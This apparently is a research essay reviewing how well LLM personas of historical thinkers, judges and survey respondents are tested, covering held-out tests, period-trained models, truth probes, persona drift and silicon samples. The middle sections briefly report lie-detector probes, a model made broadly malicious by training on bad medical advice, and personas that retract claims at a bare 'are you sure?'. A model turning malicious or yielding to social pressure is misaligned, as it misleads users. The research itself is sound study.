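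In *Beyond Profile*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test with an answer key, rather than impressions, to evaluate a simulated thinker. Their CharacterBot imitates Lu Xun, the Chinese writer famous for his critical essays on society. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 638 of his essays, both as he wrote them and in a version that changes "I" to "Lu Xun points out that". They then trained it on three tasks: choosing his opinion from four options, answering questions in his voice, and rewriting plain sentences in his style. GPT-4o wrote the exercises from the essays. The researchers used a tenth of the exercises as the test, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, graded everything except the multiple-choice answers.

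| Model | Multiple choice | Content of answers (1–5) | Style of answers (1–5) | Style of rewritten sentences (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterBot | 88.0% | 3.21 | 2.89 | 0.94 |
| Tongyi Xingchen, a role-play service | 78.8% | 3.17 | 2.82 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B without the training | 78.7% | 2.83 | 2.82 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 3.21 | 2.54 | 0.47 |

CharacterBot's big advantage is in rewriting sentences. It only matched GPT-4o, which had no special training on Lu Xun, on the content of its answers, although two human readers with literary expertise rated CharacterBot higher (3.76 against 3.49). This resembles the earlier finding from interviews with public figures, where fine-tuning seemed to teach a model how people talk more than what they know.

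The test also measures knowledge of Lu Xun's essays, which is narrower than his way of thinking. The researchers held back some exercises for the test but no essays, so CharacterBot had read every essay it was asked about. One question asks why Chinese literature has not progressed. The answer marked as right is the one Lu Xun gives in an essay, that there has been no real revolution behind it, while GPT-4o blamed the influence of old-school figures. The rules for writing the questions forbade going beyond the essay. CharacterBot's score of 88 per cent shows that it learned the essays well, but it is little evidence of what Lu Xun would have thought about a subject he never wrote about.

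### Keeping the answer out of the model

A persona may give the person's real answer because the model saw that answer in its training data, or because it inferred the answer from the person's other views. Only inference helps someone with a new question. Testing for it requires a real answer that the model has never read, and it is much easier to keep a text out of the prompt than out of the training data.

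The cleanest test uses answers the thinker has not published. Dennett's answers were new to the model, but he had already discussed nearly all of their themes in print. A stricter experiment would ask a living thinker about something they have never addressed, seal the answers, and then put the same questions to the persona and to the same model without a persona. If the plain model's answers come just as close to the thinker's, the persona has affected only the style of the answers.

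When the person won't cooperate, testers can use texts that appeared after the model's training. The comparison of 100 public figures described earlier came close to this by testing personas on each person's latest interviews, although some of those may have been in GPT-4.1's training data. New texts by dead thinkers are rare, but scholars are still reading for the first time some of the scrolls that Vesuvius buried at Herculaneum, many of which are Epicurean philosophy. A tester could ask an Epicurean persona about the subject of a newly deciphered passage before the model is trained on it.

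A persona can also be tested on views the thinker later abandoned. Wittgenstein came to reject much of his early work, so a persona of him in 1921 should defend the early view. If it gives the later one, knowledge from after 1921 has leaked in. A model trained on a thinker's whole career can easily make such slips. In 2022, the Dennett model generated an answer in which his book *Freedom Evolves*, published in 2003, was due out the following year. This test is better at exposing leaks than at showing that a model can infer a thinker's views, because the early books are in its training data too.

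### Predicting votes

Judges and committee members are good subjects for such tests because they regularly decide new questions and their decisions are recorded, though a persona can match their votes without reasoning as they do. *DRAssist* (2025) reports that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo correctly predicted 83 per cent of individual US Supreme Court justices' votes from the other eight justices' votes in the same case and the past votes of all nine, ignoring what the cases were about. A persona given the same information would have to predict votes more accurately than a method like this before its votes counted as evidence that it reasons like the justice.

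*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) makes a more careful comparison. The researchers profile each justice on 14 tendencies in legal reasoning, using only opinions from before the case in question, and have a model predict the justice's answer. In the control condition, the prompt says only to predict a justice's answer. The difference between the two conditions shows what the profile adds. The prompt also tells the model not to use information about the real outcome, but a model trained on that information can't be relied on to ignore it. *Judge AI* (2026) raises the same concern about published cases, whose results may be in the training data.

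*Judge AI* avoids that problem by giving a model the materials from an earlier experiment with human judges. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges did, and its decisions closely matched those of law students. The study did not try to imitate any particular judge, but its result suggests that a model may tend towards the textbook version of a role. A simulated thinker might then follow the thinker's doctrine more strictly than the real person would, much as the Dennett model did on robots.

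Oral argument allows a more detailed test than a verdict does, because the transcript records what each justice asked next. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) has a model read the argument so far and produce a named justice's next remark. The prompt instructs the model to keep remarks consistent with the justice's "known politics", which may make the persona recognisable but less likely to reproduce the justice's unexpected remarks.

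The most detailed recent test simulated the committee that sets US interest rates. Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, built personas of 17 of its 19 members by giving GPT-4o-mini a short biography of each member and relevant statements retrieved from their speeches, testimony and meetings. To check first whether the personas differed, they asked all 17 the same 30 questions. A simple classifier correctly identified which persona had produced an answer 48 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent by chance. When the personas were given only the biographies, its accuracy was 13 per cent, and it identified five of the 17 less often than chance.

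To test accuracy as well as distinctiveness, Helm and Dassori held back 40 real statements from each member, showed the persona the opening words of each statement, and had it write the rest. They then used another classifier to separate the real statements from the completed ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy, it scored 0.23, close to the 0.15 it scored when separating two batches of the member's own statements. However, the "real" statements were short summaries of positions that a language model had extracted from the documents, which may have removed some of the members' own style.

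The personas also ranked the members from those keenest to raise rates to those keenest to cut them. This ranking agreed fairly well with the members' reputations in the news, with a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But averaging the numerical representations of everything each member had said, without any persona, gave the same correlation. The simulation was therefore no better than the members' recorded words for measuring a stable, well-documented disposition.

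Predicting decisions under changing conditions is harder. Helm and Dassori told the personas the current inflation, unemployment and interest rates, and gave them only statements that were public before each meeting. An index built from the answers predicted whether the committee would raise, hold or cut rates with 69 per cent accuracy between 2022 and 2025, compared with 47 per cent for always guessing the most common outcome. However, GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024, so its training data may have included information about many of those meetings. The same problem may affect *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), in which a simulated committee debated and voted. It predicted the decisions of 2023 and 2024 with 93.75 per cent accuracy, or 15 out of 16 at eight meetings a year. Even without this problem, accurate forecasts of the committee's decisions would not show that its individual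 members were simulated accurately, because errors about individuals can cancel out in a group forecast, as they can in surveys of simulated populations.

### Models that have never heard of the future

A more drastic way to keep out later knowledge is to train a model from scratch on old text alone. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this with 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of historical English. They taught their model, TypewriterLM, to follow instructions using only vocabulary from the historical documents, and used a list of 2,344 events to test what it knows and whether its knowledge stops at the cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a similar family of models, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Fine-tuning a modern model on old books takes less computing power, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026) points out that such a model has no real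 cutoff, because it retains everything it learned before the fine-tuning.

Models like these would allow a held-out test of simulations of some dead thinkers. Bertrand Russell published a great deal before 1913 and went on publishing for more than half a century. A tester could build a Russell persona on TypewriterLM from his early work, ask it about a question he first took up in the 1920s, and compare its answer with his. The test wouldn't be valid on a modern model, which could have seen his later work in training.

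Period models are still poor at answering questions. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared one of them, Talkie-1930, with current commercial models on 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts of 1831 to 1930. Each question describes a context that the answer must fit. For instance, a model must say how central the British official Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian of 1922 would have put it. The real historian insisted that Indians had led the way and that Hindu College existed long before Macaulay wrote his famous minute, whereas a British-run commission of 1882 gave Macaulay the credit. An answer could therefore suit the period but express the wrong person's view.

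Another model scored each written answer by comparing it with the real passage and several decoys. Real passages that the researchers held back score an average of 90 points on this scale.

| Model | Writing that fits the context | Knowledge and inference | Resemblance to human period prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, trained to follow instructions | 32.9 | 22.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 11.9 |
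| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 53.8 | 62.7 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 96.1 | 23.7 |

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also imitated style better than substance. Its prose looked by far the most authentic, but it scored slightly lower on knowledge than the ordinary version and well below the newest models on fitting the context. Models have improved quickly. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored only 26.0 in the first column. A 2026 model given Dennett's books would very likely fool more experts than GPT-3 did.

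The main stylistic problem for the best models is now caricature rather than anachronism. When GPT-6 Astra imitates someone writing in 1884, a program trained to date prose usually places the result within about four years of the target. But Underwood and colleagues found that models made characters from 19th-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and made women exaggeratedly pious. Buchner's raters noticed the same fault in the simulated Marx, who addressed his comrades in almost every sentence. Models can often detect this fault in their own writing. When a reasoning model had to choose between its own weak answer and the real one, it picked the real one 71 to 84 per cent of the time, so having a panel's personas check their drafts might reduce caricature.

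These scores may not hold for Aristotle or Mill. The researchers avoided famous authors so that models would be unlikely to have memorised the answers, and in a check on 16 of the books, four models failed to fill in a missing name in all 240 attempts. Models have been trained many times over on a famous thinker's works, along with centuries of commentary. That should make their answers better informed, but it also makes them almost impossible to test on old texts, which the models may have memorised.

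### Invented quotations

Users may forgive a persona for a debatable opinion more readily than for an invented quotation. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often personas of historical thinkers invent quotations. The closest check in the Dennett study was for the opposite fault, copying. In 3,240 words of machine answers, the researchers found 21 strings of six or more words that also occurred in Dennett's works, nearly all of them stock phrases such as "to fall into the trap of". But the model reused Dennett's five-word phrases more often than Dennett did, with about 3.8 different ones per hundred words against his 2.4. The researchers suggest that it may be a "supernormal" Dennett, with his verbal habits exaggerated.

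A useful test would check every quotation a persona gives against a scholarly edition of the thinker's complete works. Some would be genuine, some altered, some from another author and some invented. Translation complicates this, because a persona of Aristotle that answers in English may render a real Greek sentence in words that no published translation uses. The tester would also need to count genuine quotations that the persona uses to support something the thinker did not mean, which takes a reader who knows the context.

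Retrieval should reduce invention, but it depends on the accuracy of the archive. *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) describes a museum exhibit in which a life-size Theodore Roosevelt talks to visitors, drawing on about 300,000 records. A language model transcribed the documents, and archivists correct the transcriptions over time, but records become searchable before anyone has reviewed them. A misread letter could therefore lead the exhibit to attribute to Roosevelt something he never said, even though every answer has a source. The paper reports lessons from running the exhibit, not results from a controlled test, so the exhibit's error rate is unknown.

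### When there may be no right answer

When visitors ask Roosevelt about the present, the exhibit looks for a historical parallel in the archive. A question about technology companies, for example, might become one about the railway trusts. The facts in the reply can all be true, but the claim that the two cases are alike comes from the program rather than from Roosevelt.

For any persona of a dead thinker, there may be no fact about how the thinker would answer a new question, which is a worse problem than a lack of evidence. Aristotle, who died in 322 BC, would need an explanation of what a ventilator is before he could answer a question about one. If he also learned modern biology, he might give up some of the assumptions behind his ethics, and if he learned how slavery ended, he might revise parts of the *Politics*. His answer would depend on how much he learned and which views he abandoned,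 and his writings don't determine either.

A claim about how Dennett would answer questions in 2022, or how a committee member will vote next, is a prediction that the person's actual answer or vote can prove wrong. Aristotle can't be asked about ventilators, so a persona's answer on his behalf is at most an interpretation, meaning a claim about which conclusion his texts best support. Scholars can still explain why an interpretation is bad.

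According to Daily Nous' *Philosophical Uses for LLMs*, the research analyst Kelly Truelove customised ChatGPT to be especially familiar with the Roman poet Lucretius and the philosophy of Epicurus that his poem sets out. Daily Nous' *AI As History of Philosophy Tool* includes this LucretiusGPT's response to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device from 1974 that would give its user any experiences they liked, though none of the events would be real. Although Epicurus held that pleasure is the highest good, the response was that he would refuse to plug in, because the machine offers only the illusion of pleasure and because he valued the truth about nature.

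Both reasons are open to challenge. Someone in the machine has false beliefs, but the pleasure is real. And Epicurus says in his *Principal Doctrines* that we would have no need to study nature if fears about the heavens and death did not trouble us, which makes truth a means to peace of mind. The same work contains a better argument for refusing. Epicurus thought that once pain is gone, pleasure cannot increase but only vary, so a person who is already tranquil has nothing to gain from the machine. LucretiusGPT may therefore have given a defensible answer for weak reasons, and a user who saw only the answer would miss this.

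Philosophers who commented on the exercise disagreed about its point. One, writing as P.D., argued that anyone who extends a historical figure's view to new matters is doing original philosophy, and that people shouldn't hand this over to an algorithm. Kenny Easwaran replied that readers of philosophy judge arguments for themselves, so a good objection is good wherever it comes from. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that readers should judge a persona's answer to a new question by its argument and use the thinker's name as a guide to where the premises came from. Another commenter wanted a Kant persona to answer questions about obscure texts by Kant that he would never get round to reading, and those questions do have right answers.

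Excluding modern knowledge from a model doesn't make its predictions reliable either. A model trained only on text up to 1913 can't discuss a ventilator until someone describes one to it, and the description brings in modern ideas. An earlier study, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), found that only training from scratch on old text guarantees that a model will be free of anachronism, but it also allows that some anachronism may be unavoidable in any model that can hold a conversation. *Chronologic* cites the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who saw historical understanding as a meeting between two worlds, never a reconstruction of one untouched by the other. On that view, a persona that knows both Epicurus and Nozick is in the right position to interpret, provided it doesn't present the result as testimony.

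Researchers could score interpretations by borrowing a technique from *Chronologic*. For some questions, Underwood and colleagues had several authentic answers and held one back to see how much genuine answers differ. For Epicurus on the experience machine, several specialists could each write a short answer with the passages that support it. Other specialists would then grade these answers, the persona's answer, and one from the same model without a persona, without knowing who wrote which. If the persona's answer does about as well as a specialist's, it is a respectable reading. The specialists may well disagree about whether Epicurus would plug in. An ordinary summary of the scholarship can easily report that disagreement, but a persona that answers as "I, Epicurus" has no natural way to do so.

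## Whether a model takes on the beliefs it states

A language model playing Darwin in 1882 will deny knowing about DNA, although it could have explained DNA a moment earlier. The model must still contain that knowledge. It is less clear whether it still treats Darwin's mistakes as mistakes while voicing them, or whether playing the part changes that too. The answer affects whether a panel can meet Mill's demand for opponents who believe what they say. It also bears on the more practical worry that a persona will give up its view too easily when challenged.

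### What a truth probe reads

As a model processes a sentence, each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the sentence is true. To build one, researchers give the model statements they already know to be true or false, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa." They record the activations at the end of each statement and find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. They can then apply the same weights to new sentences.

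A high score means that a sentence's activations resemble those of the true statements in the training set. Perhaps the model in some sense takes the sentence to be true, but true and false statements also differ in other ways, and *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe may learn to do its sorting task without revealing what the model encodes. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests in which something that usually goes along with truth points the wrong way:

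- In a quiz that rewards wrong answers, the false answer becomes the more likely continuation.
- The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so.
- The instructions ask for an answer in square brackets, and only the false answer obeys them.

Every earlier probe in the comparison failed at least one test. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain statements did well on the quiz but scored only 0.62 on Nora's sums, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.07 on the brackets, so it almost always ranked false statements that followed instructions above true ones that broke them.

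The same probe scored only 0.63 on a mix of the model's ordinary correct answers and answers it had given in character, for example as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that also included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, so that following instructions no longer always meant answering correctly. It scored 0.98 overall, and at least 0.988 on each of the five historical personas. When Llama speaks as an astronomer who thinks the sun goes round the earth, its activations still distinguish that claim from the correct one. However, a probe can recover information that doesn't affect what the model says next, so researchers also need to look at behaviour.

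### Fifteen personas and their mistakes

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses both kinds of evidence, and uses "belief" only as shorthand for what the two suggest together. Ten of its 15 personas are historical people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and the other five are types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Because all the statements are false by present-day knowledge, comparing the two sets shows what the role changes when truth is held constant.

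The researchers made the personas in four ways:

- a prompt describing the person's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge;
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never name the person;
- fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers;
- Open Character Training, in which the model learns to prefer answers that follow a short written account of the character's voice and worldview, and then trains on descriptions of itself as that character.

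They ran the main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the central ones on a much smaller model, Qwen 3 8B. All the methods except the biographical questions produced convincing identities. Llama answered questions about details such as its name and birthplace in character 100 per cent of the time when prompted, and 98.4 per cent of the time after fine-tuning. For answers to open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, another model acting as judge gave the prompted personas 59 out of 100 for being in character and the fine-tuned ones 87.

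To test whether the model took on a persona's beliefs along with its identity, Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the probe scores so that 0 was the average for known falsehoods and 1 the average for known truths. They also had each persona assert a falsehood that the person it was modeled on would have believed, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim.

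| Training and model | Shift of believed falsehoods towards "true" (0–1) | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers, Llama | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| In-character answers, Qwen | 0.04 | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Character training, Llama | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Character training, Qwen | 0.089 | 41.6% | 53.8% |

Elsewhere, the paper describes the two character-training figures in the first column as the rise of believed falsehoods relative to rejected ones, which isn't quite the same measure as the figures for in-character answers. The two methods still differ on that relative measure. At a deeper layer of Llama, character training scored 0.20 and fine-tuning on answers scored −0.03.

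An insensitive probe probably doesn't explain the small shifts. For comparison, the researchers trained models on bad medical advice, which is known to make a model broadly malicious. In Llama, the probe's scores for falsehoods that denied or praised historical atrocities then moved 0.28 towards "true", and the model defended 56 per cent of its false claims. But models trained this way also defended harmless errors, so a high rate of defence can partly reflect a general tendency to stand by what they have said.

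Fine-tuned personas defended 64.9 per cent of the true statements that the people they imitate would have accepted, 14.2 per cent of the falsehoods those people would have believed and 0.5 per cent of the falsehoods they would have rejected, so stubbornness doesn't explain the results. Prompted personas, which most panels use, defended the falsehoods those people would have believed even less often.

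### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a "protection gap" of 0.93 for fine-tuned personas and 0.86 for prompted ones. One of their Darwin statements helps to show why these figures are compatible with a shift of 0.05, even though they seem to conflict with it. "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false, but physicists in 1882 believed it. A false statement that Darwin would have rejected might be "Sound travels faster than light."

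Suppose both start with a raw probe score of −1, on the false side of the line. The table applies the average changes that the researchers found after fine-tuning for each kind of statement at one layer of Llama.

| Statement | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aether carries light (believed) | −1.00 | −0.07 | −1.07 |
| Sound is faster than light (rejected) | −1.00 | −1.67 | −2.67 |

The protection gap is the difference between the two changes, here 1.60. (The 0.93 comes from a deeper layer.) The gap is large because the score for the statement about sound fell a long way, while the score for the aether statement hardly moved, and did not move towards "true". Scores fell for every kind of statement, even plain truths, presumably because the persona's instructions and the chat format shift them all. The role prevented most of that fall for the believed falsehoods.

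The gap is also in raw probe units, whereas the 0.05 is on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers rescaled the gap in a similar way, it was only 0.08 at the layer used in the table. A bigger gap also doesn't mean a deeper belief, since character training produced a smaller gap (0.56) than a simple prompt did. On the 0–1 scale, statements like the one about the aether rose from about 0.38 to 0.43 after fine-tuning, while true statements that the persona would have accepted were at 0.86.

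If a user tells this Darwin that many experts disagree about the aether, he will probably back down. The real Darwin could have replied that most experts agreed with him. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the models often retract a claim while staying in character, so the user may mistake a concession in Darwin's voice for open-mindedness.

A character-trained Darwin would be more likely to hold his ground. But on Llama, character-trained personas were 37.5 percentage points more likely than the untrained model to deny modern truths that their originals would not have accepted. The members of a panel built this way would be more convinced of their views but worse informed.

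### When the probe follows the speaker

Other evidence suggests that a role can affect a model more deeply than this. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B as though it had written its own side of them. They had trained their probe to keep working even when the user declares an "opposite day" on which all answers should be reversed. But during a conversation in which the model came to claim that it was conscious, the probe's scores for claims of consciousness changed from false to true. General science questions kept roughly the same scores.

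In another of their scripts, which resembles a two-member panel, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readings swing back and forth depending on which side is speaking. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the swings as role-play rather than changes of belief, partly because a script written by another model had much the same effect as a conversation Gemma took part in.

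This is hard to reconcile fully with the finding that role-play leaves the truth signal almost untouched. Length may explain part of the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues scored isolated statements and von Klinski and colleagues tested single exchanges, so neither study shows what happens in a sustained argument. The topic may matter too, since people still disagree about whether a model is conscious but not about the aether. Sturgeon and colleagues deliberately left out religious claims, aesthetic opinions and anything still debatable, which covers most of what people would ask a panel about. Perhaps a model playing Kant does represent Kant's view of lying as true while Kant is speaking. But it would be a strange sort of conviction if the truth signal reversed when Mill spoke next.

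### How long a role lasts

A persona also has to last through the discussion. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of three models playing up to 275 roles and found that the roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the default Assistant. Reviewers and consultants were close to the Assistant, while "zealot" was among the roles least like it in two of the three models. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant persona, since emotional conversations and questions about the model's own workings can move it away from that persona.

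Models tend to drift away from an assigned persona and back towards their default behaviour. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds of conversation. The characters' knowledge, style and consistency declined, and their measured personalities came to resemble those of the same models without a persona. The decline was worse when users gave the characters ordinary tasks than when they interviewed them about themselves. A panel is more like the ordinary tasks, because its members have a question to answer. However, the conversations in the study were longer than 99.99 per cent of those in a large collection of real chats.

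A shorter experiment also found a steep decline. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which one of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them the student's. Four models rated the student's symptoms after every fourth turn, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, and the decline had begun by the eighth turn.

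Leins and colleagues tried several remedies, but none stopped the later decline. A two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 per cent, and repeating the whole description slowed it by 35 to 38 per cent. Having another model identify which symptoms had faded and write an instruction about them worked best, slowing the decline by 87 per cent.

A model may keep up a philosopher's doctrine for longer than a student's restlessness, because each question about justice prompts it to draw on Mill's views of justice, while the friend in this experiment never mentioned ADHD. A panel's designer could easily repeat each persona's description before every reply, but the more effective remedy would be harder to copy. A person or another model would have to detect when the Kant persona leaves out something Kant would say, which requires the same knowledge of Kant that the persona was supposed to supply.

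### How a persona changes its mind

A panel whose members reply to one another relies on each persona responding to arguments roughly as the person would. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on ordinary people. The 391 participants, all in the UK, gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, they rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, rated their agreement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This gave 1,173 cases in which someone could have changed their mind. Six models then simulated every participant from a description of their background, personality, familiarity with the topic and starting opinion.

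When the models were given a participant's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias. Their average error for an individual still ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 of a point, and the sixth model's was 0.90. These errors are large for such a short scale, particularly since many participants didn't change their opinion. When the models also had to estimate the starting opinion, all six failed. Leaving out the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference.

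The models' stated opinions also changed more often than people's did, but in smaller steps, and most of the models gave too many neutral answers. Their rankings of the comments had almost no relation to the participants' rankings, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. Different personas on the same model tended to rank the same comments highly, whereas the real people disagreed about which were convincing.

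Simulating a dead thinker is harder in one respect. Nobody can supply Aristotle's starting opinion on ventilators, so the model has to invent one and then revise it. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each round starts from slightly less realistic opinions than the last. If a simulated Marx softens his position after hearing from a simulated Hayek, that is weak evidence that Hayek's argument would have moved Marx. The change may only reflect these models' tendency to move slightly towards the middle.

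### An actor or a weak advocate

A prompted persona therefore voices positions that its model mostly does not treat as true, at least when those positions are factual mistakes. One could reasonably argue that this is harmless. A barrister can make an excellent case for a client they privately think is guilty, and users can judge the reasons a persona gives, whatever the model represents internally. Keeping its modern knowledge may even make the model safer, since a model playing a medieval physician on a ventilator panel should not actually believe in bleeding feverish patients.

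But a good barrister keeps arguing a case when the judge asks "Are you sure?", even without believing it, because professional duty requires it. A persona may have neither belief nor duty. In Sturgeon and colleagues' test, the fine-tuned personas defended their claims only one time in seven when told that experts disagreed, though the challenge included no argument. On a contested question, informed people disagree by definition, so anyone can truthfully make that challenge to any member of the panel. A user who sees the simulated Kant give way may conclude that Kant's position is weak, when in fact the model had little tendency to defend it.

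How far this carries over to moral and political views is uncertain. People usually want an assistant to give up false claims, and the same personas defended true statements about two-thirds of the time. The rate for views about fairness or liberty may fall anywhere between the rates for false and true statements. It could also depend on how well a view fits the model's default outlook. In that case, a moderate liberal persona would keep defending its views while a Nietzsche persona gave them up, and the panel would lean towards the Assistant's opinions without anyone having argued for them.

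Researchers could check this by challenging each persona twice from the same starting point, once with a bare "many experts disagree" and once with a serious objection. If a persona concedes equally often to both, the user can't judge the strength of an objection from its concessions. 0xNyk's rule about naming the flaw in one's earlier argument would make some empty concessions easier to spot, though a model can probably invent a flaw as easily as it can concede.

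## Surveys of simulated respondents and simulated philosophers

If personas drift towards their model's default opinions, a large group of them should disagree with one another less than the people they represent do. Surveys make this easy to check, because pollsters have already put hundreds of questions to thousands of real people. A researcher can have a model play each of those people and answer the same questions, then compare its answers, known as a silicon sample, with the real ones.

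### The early successes

In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the method. They gave GPT-3 the demographic details of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had it predict each person's vote in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The simulated voters split between the two main parties in much the same proportions as the real ones. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included the 2020 result.

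A model can get these proportions right and still mispredict how individuals voted. Ku, Liu and colleagues note in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) that Argyle and colleagues acknowledged not testing whether their model predicted individuals correctly. This may not matter to a pollster who only needs the total, but someone who consults a panel wants to know what Mill in particular would say.

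Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did test individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, twice, two weeks apart. A model read each transcript and answered the survey as that person. The study became famous for its figure of 85 per cent, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this figure is normalised. The simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Simulations built from demographic details alone reached about 70 per cent.

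Normalising is reasonable, since people who change their own answers are hard to predict, but it makes the result sound better than it is. Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and now report plain accuracy. The last column below converts their figures to the normalised scale.

| Source of the answers | Matched the person's survey answers | As a share of the person's own consistency |
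|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone, which requires no knowledge of any individual, scores 75 per cent on the normalised scale. Giving the model a person's interview closes about half the gap between that score and the person's own consistency. Demographic details hardly help. A simulation built from them agreed with the real person 61 per cent of the time, but with a generic simulation of nobody in particular 75 per cent of the time. When the model had the interview and the other survey answers, it agreed with the person more often (73 per cent) than with the generic simulation (64 per cent).

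Park and colleagues also replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed the participants' own way of talking. Accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent, so it depended almost entirely on what people had said about their lives and views rather than on how they had said it. If the same is true of philosophers, a model given a plain summary of Hume's positions may predict his answers about as well as one given pages of his prose.

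Other researchers have had less success with detailed personas. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) simulated individuals using each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, on topics such as attitudes to hiring algorithms, the average correlation between the simulations and the people was only 0.20. The simulations were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no information about the person.

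These results may conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues' interviews improved predictions of survey answers but not of how people would play economic games for real money, where the simulations did no better than guessing that everyone would behave like the average participant. Information about a person probably helps most with questions similar to those the person has already discussed. The polling firm Verasight reports something similar for whole samples. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns's simulations came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. The two teams have opposing commercial interests, since Verasight sells surveys of real people and three of Park's team co-founded a company that develops simulations.

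Silicon samples remain useful for comparing groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a model that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time on opinion surveys, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics.

### Right totals, wrong people

Even when simulations of individuals are accurate, the simulated people can differ from one another less than the real people do. Researchers call this variance collapse. In Park and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of answers from simulations built on demographic details was 70 per cent of that of the real answers. Adding the interview and survey answers raised this to 87 per cent. The Pew Research Center, which studies public opinion, says that in the research so far, AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

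A simulated person's opinions are also easier to predict from one another than a real person's. Among the real participants, the average correlation between answers to two different questions was 0.12. It was 0.36 among the simulations built on demographic details and 0.21 among those given the fuller information.

Checking a silicon sample one question at a time will miss errors in how opinions are combined. Suppose two of four people want both higher taxes and stricter immigration rules, and the other two want neither. A model instead simulates two people who want only higher taxes and two who want only stricter rules. Half the simulated people say yes to each question, as in the real group, but none of them holds the same pair of opinions as any real person.

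Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure that catches this, the respondent coverage gap. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a single point. For every real person, they find the most similar simulated person, measuring distance as the average difference across all the questions. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which shows how badly the sample serves people with unusual combinations of views without letting one very odd person decide the result. Finally, they divide by the same figure for the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person:

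coverage gap = 95th percentile of (real person to nearest simulated person) / 95th percentile of (real person to nearest other real person)

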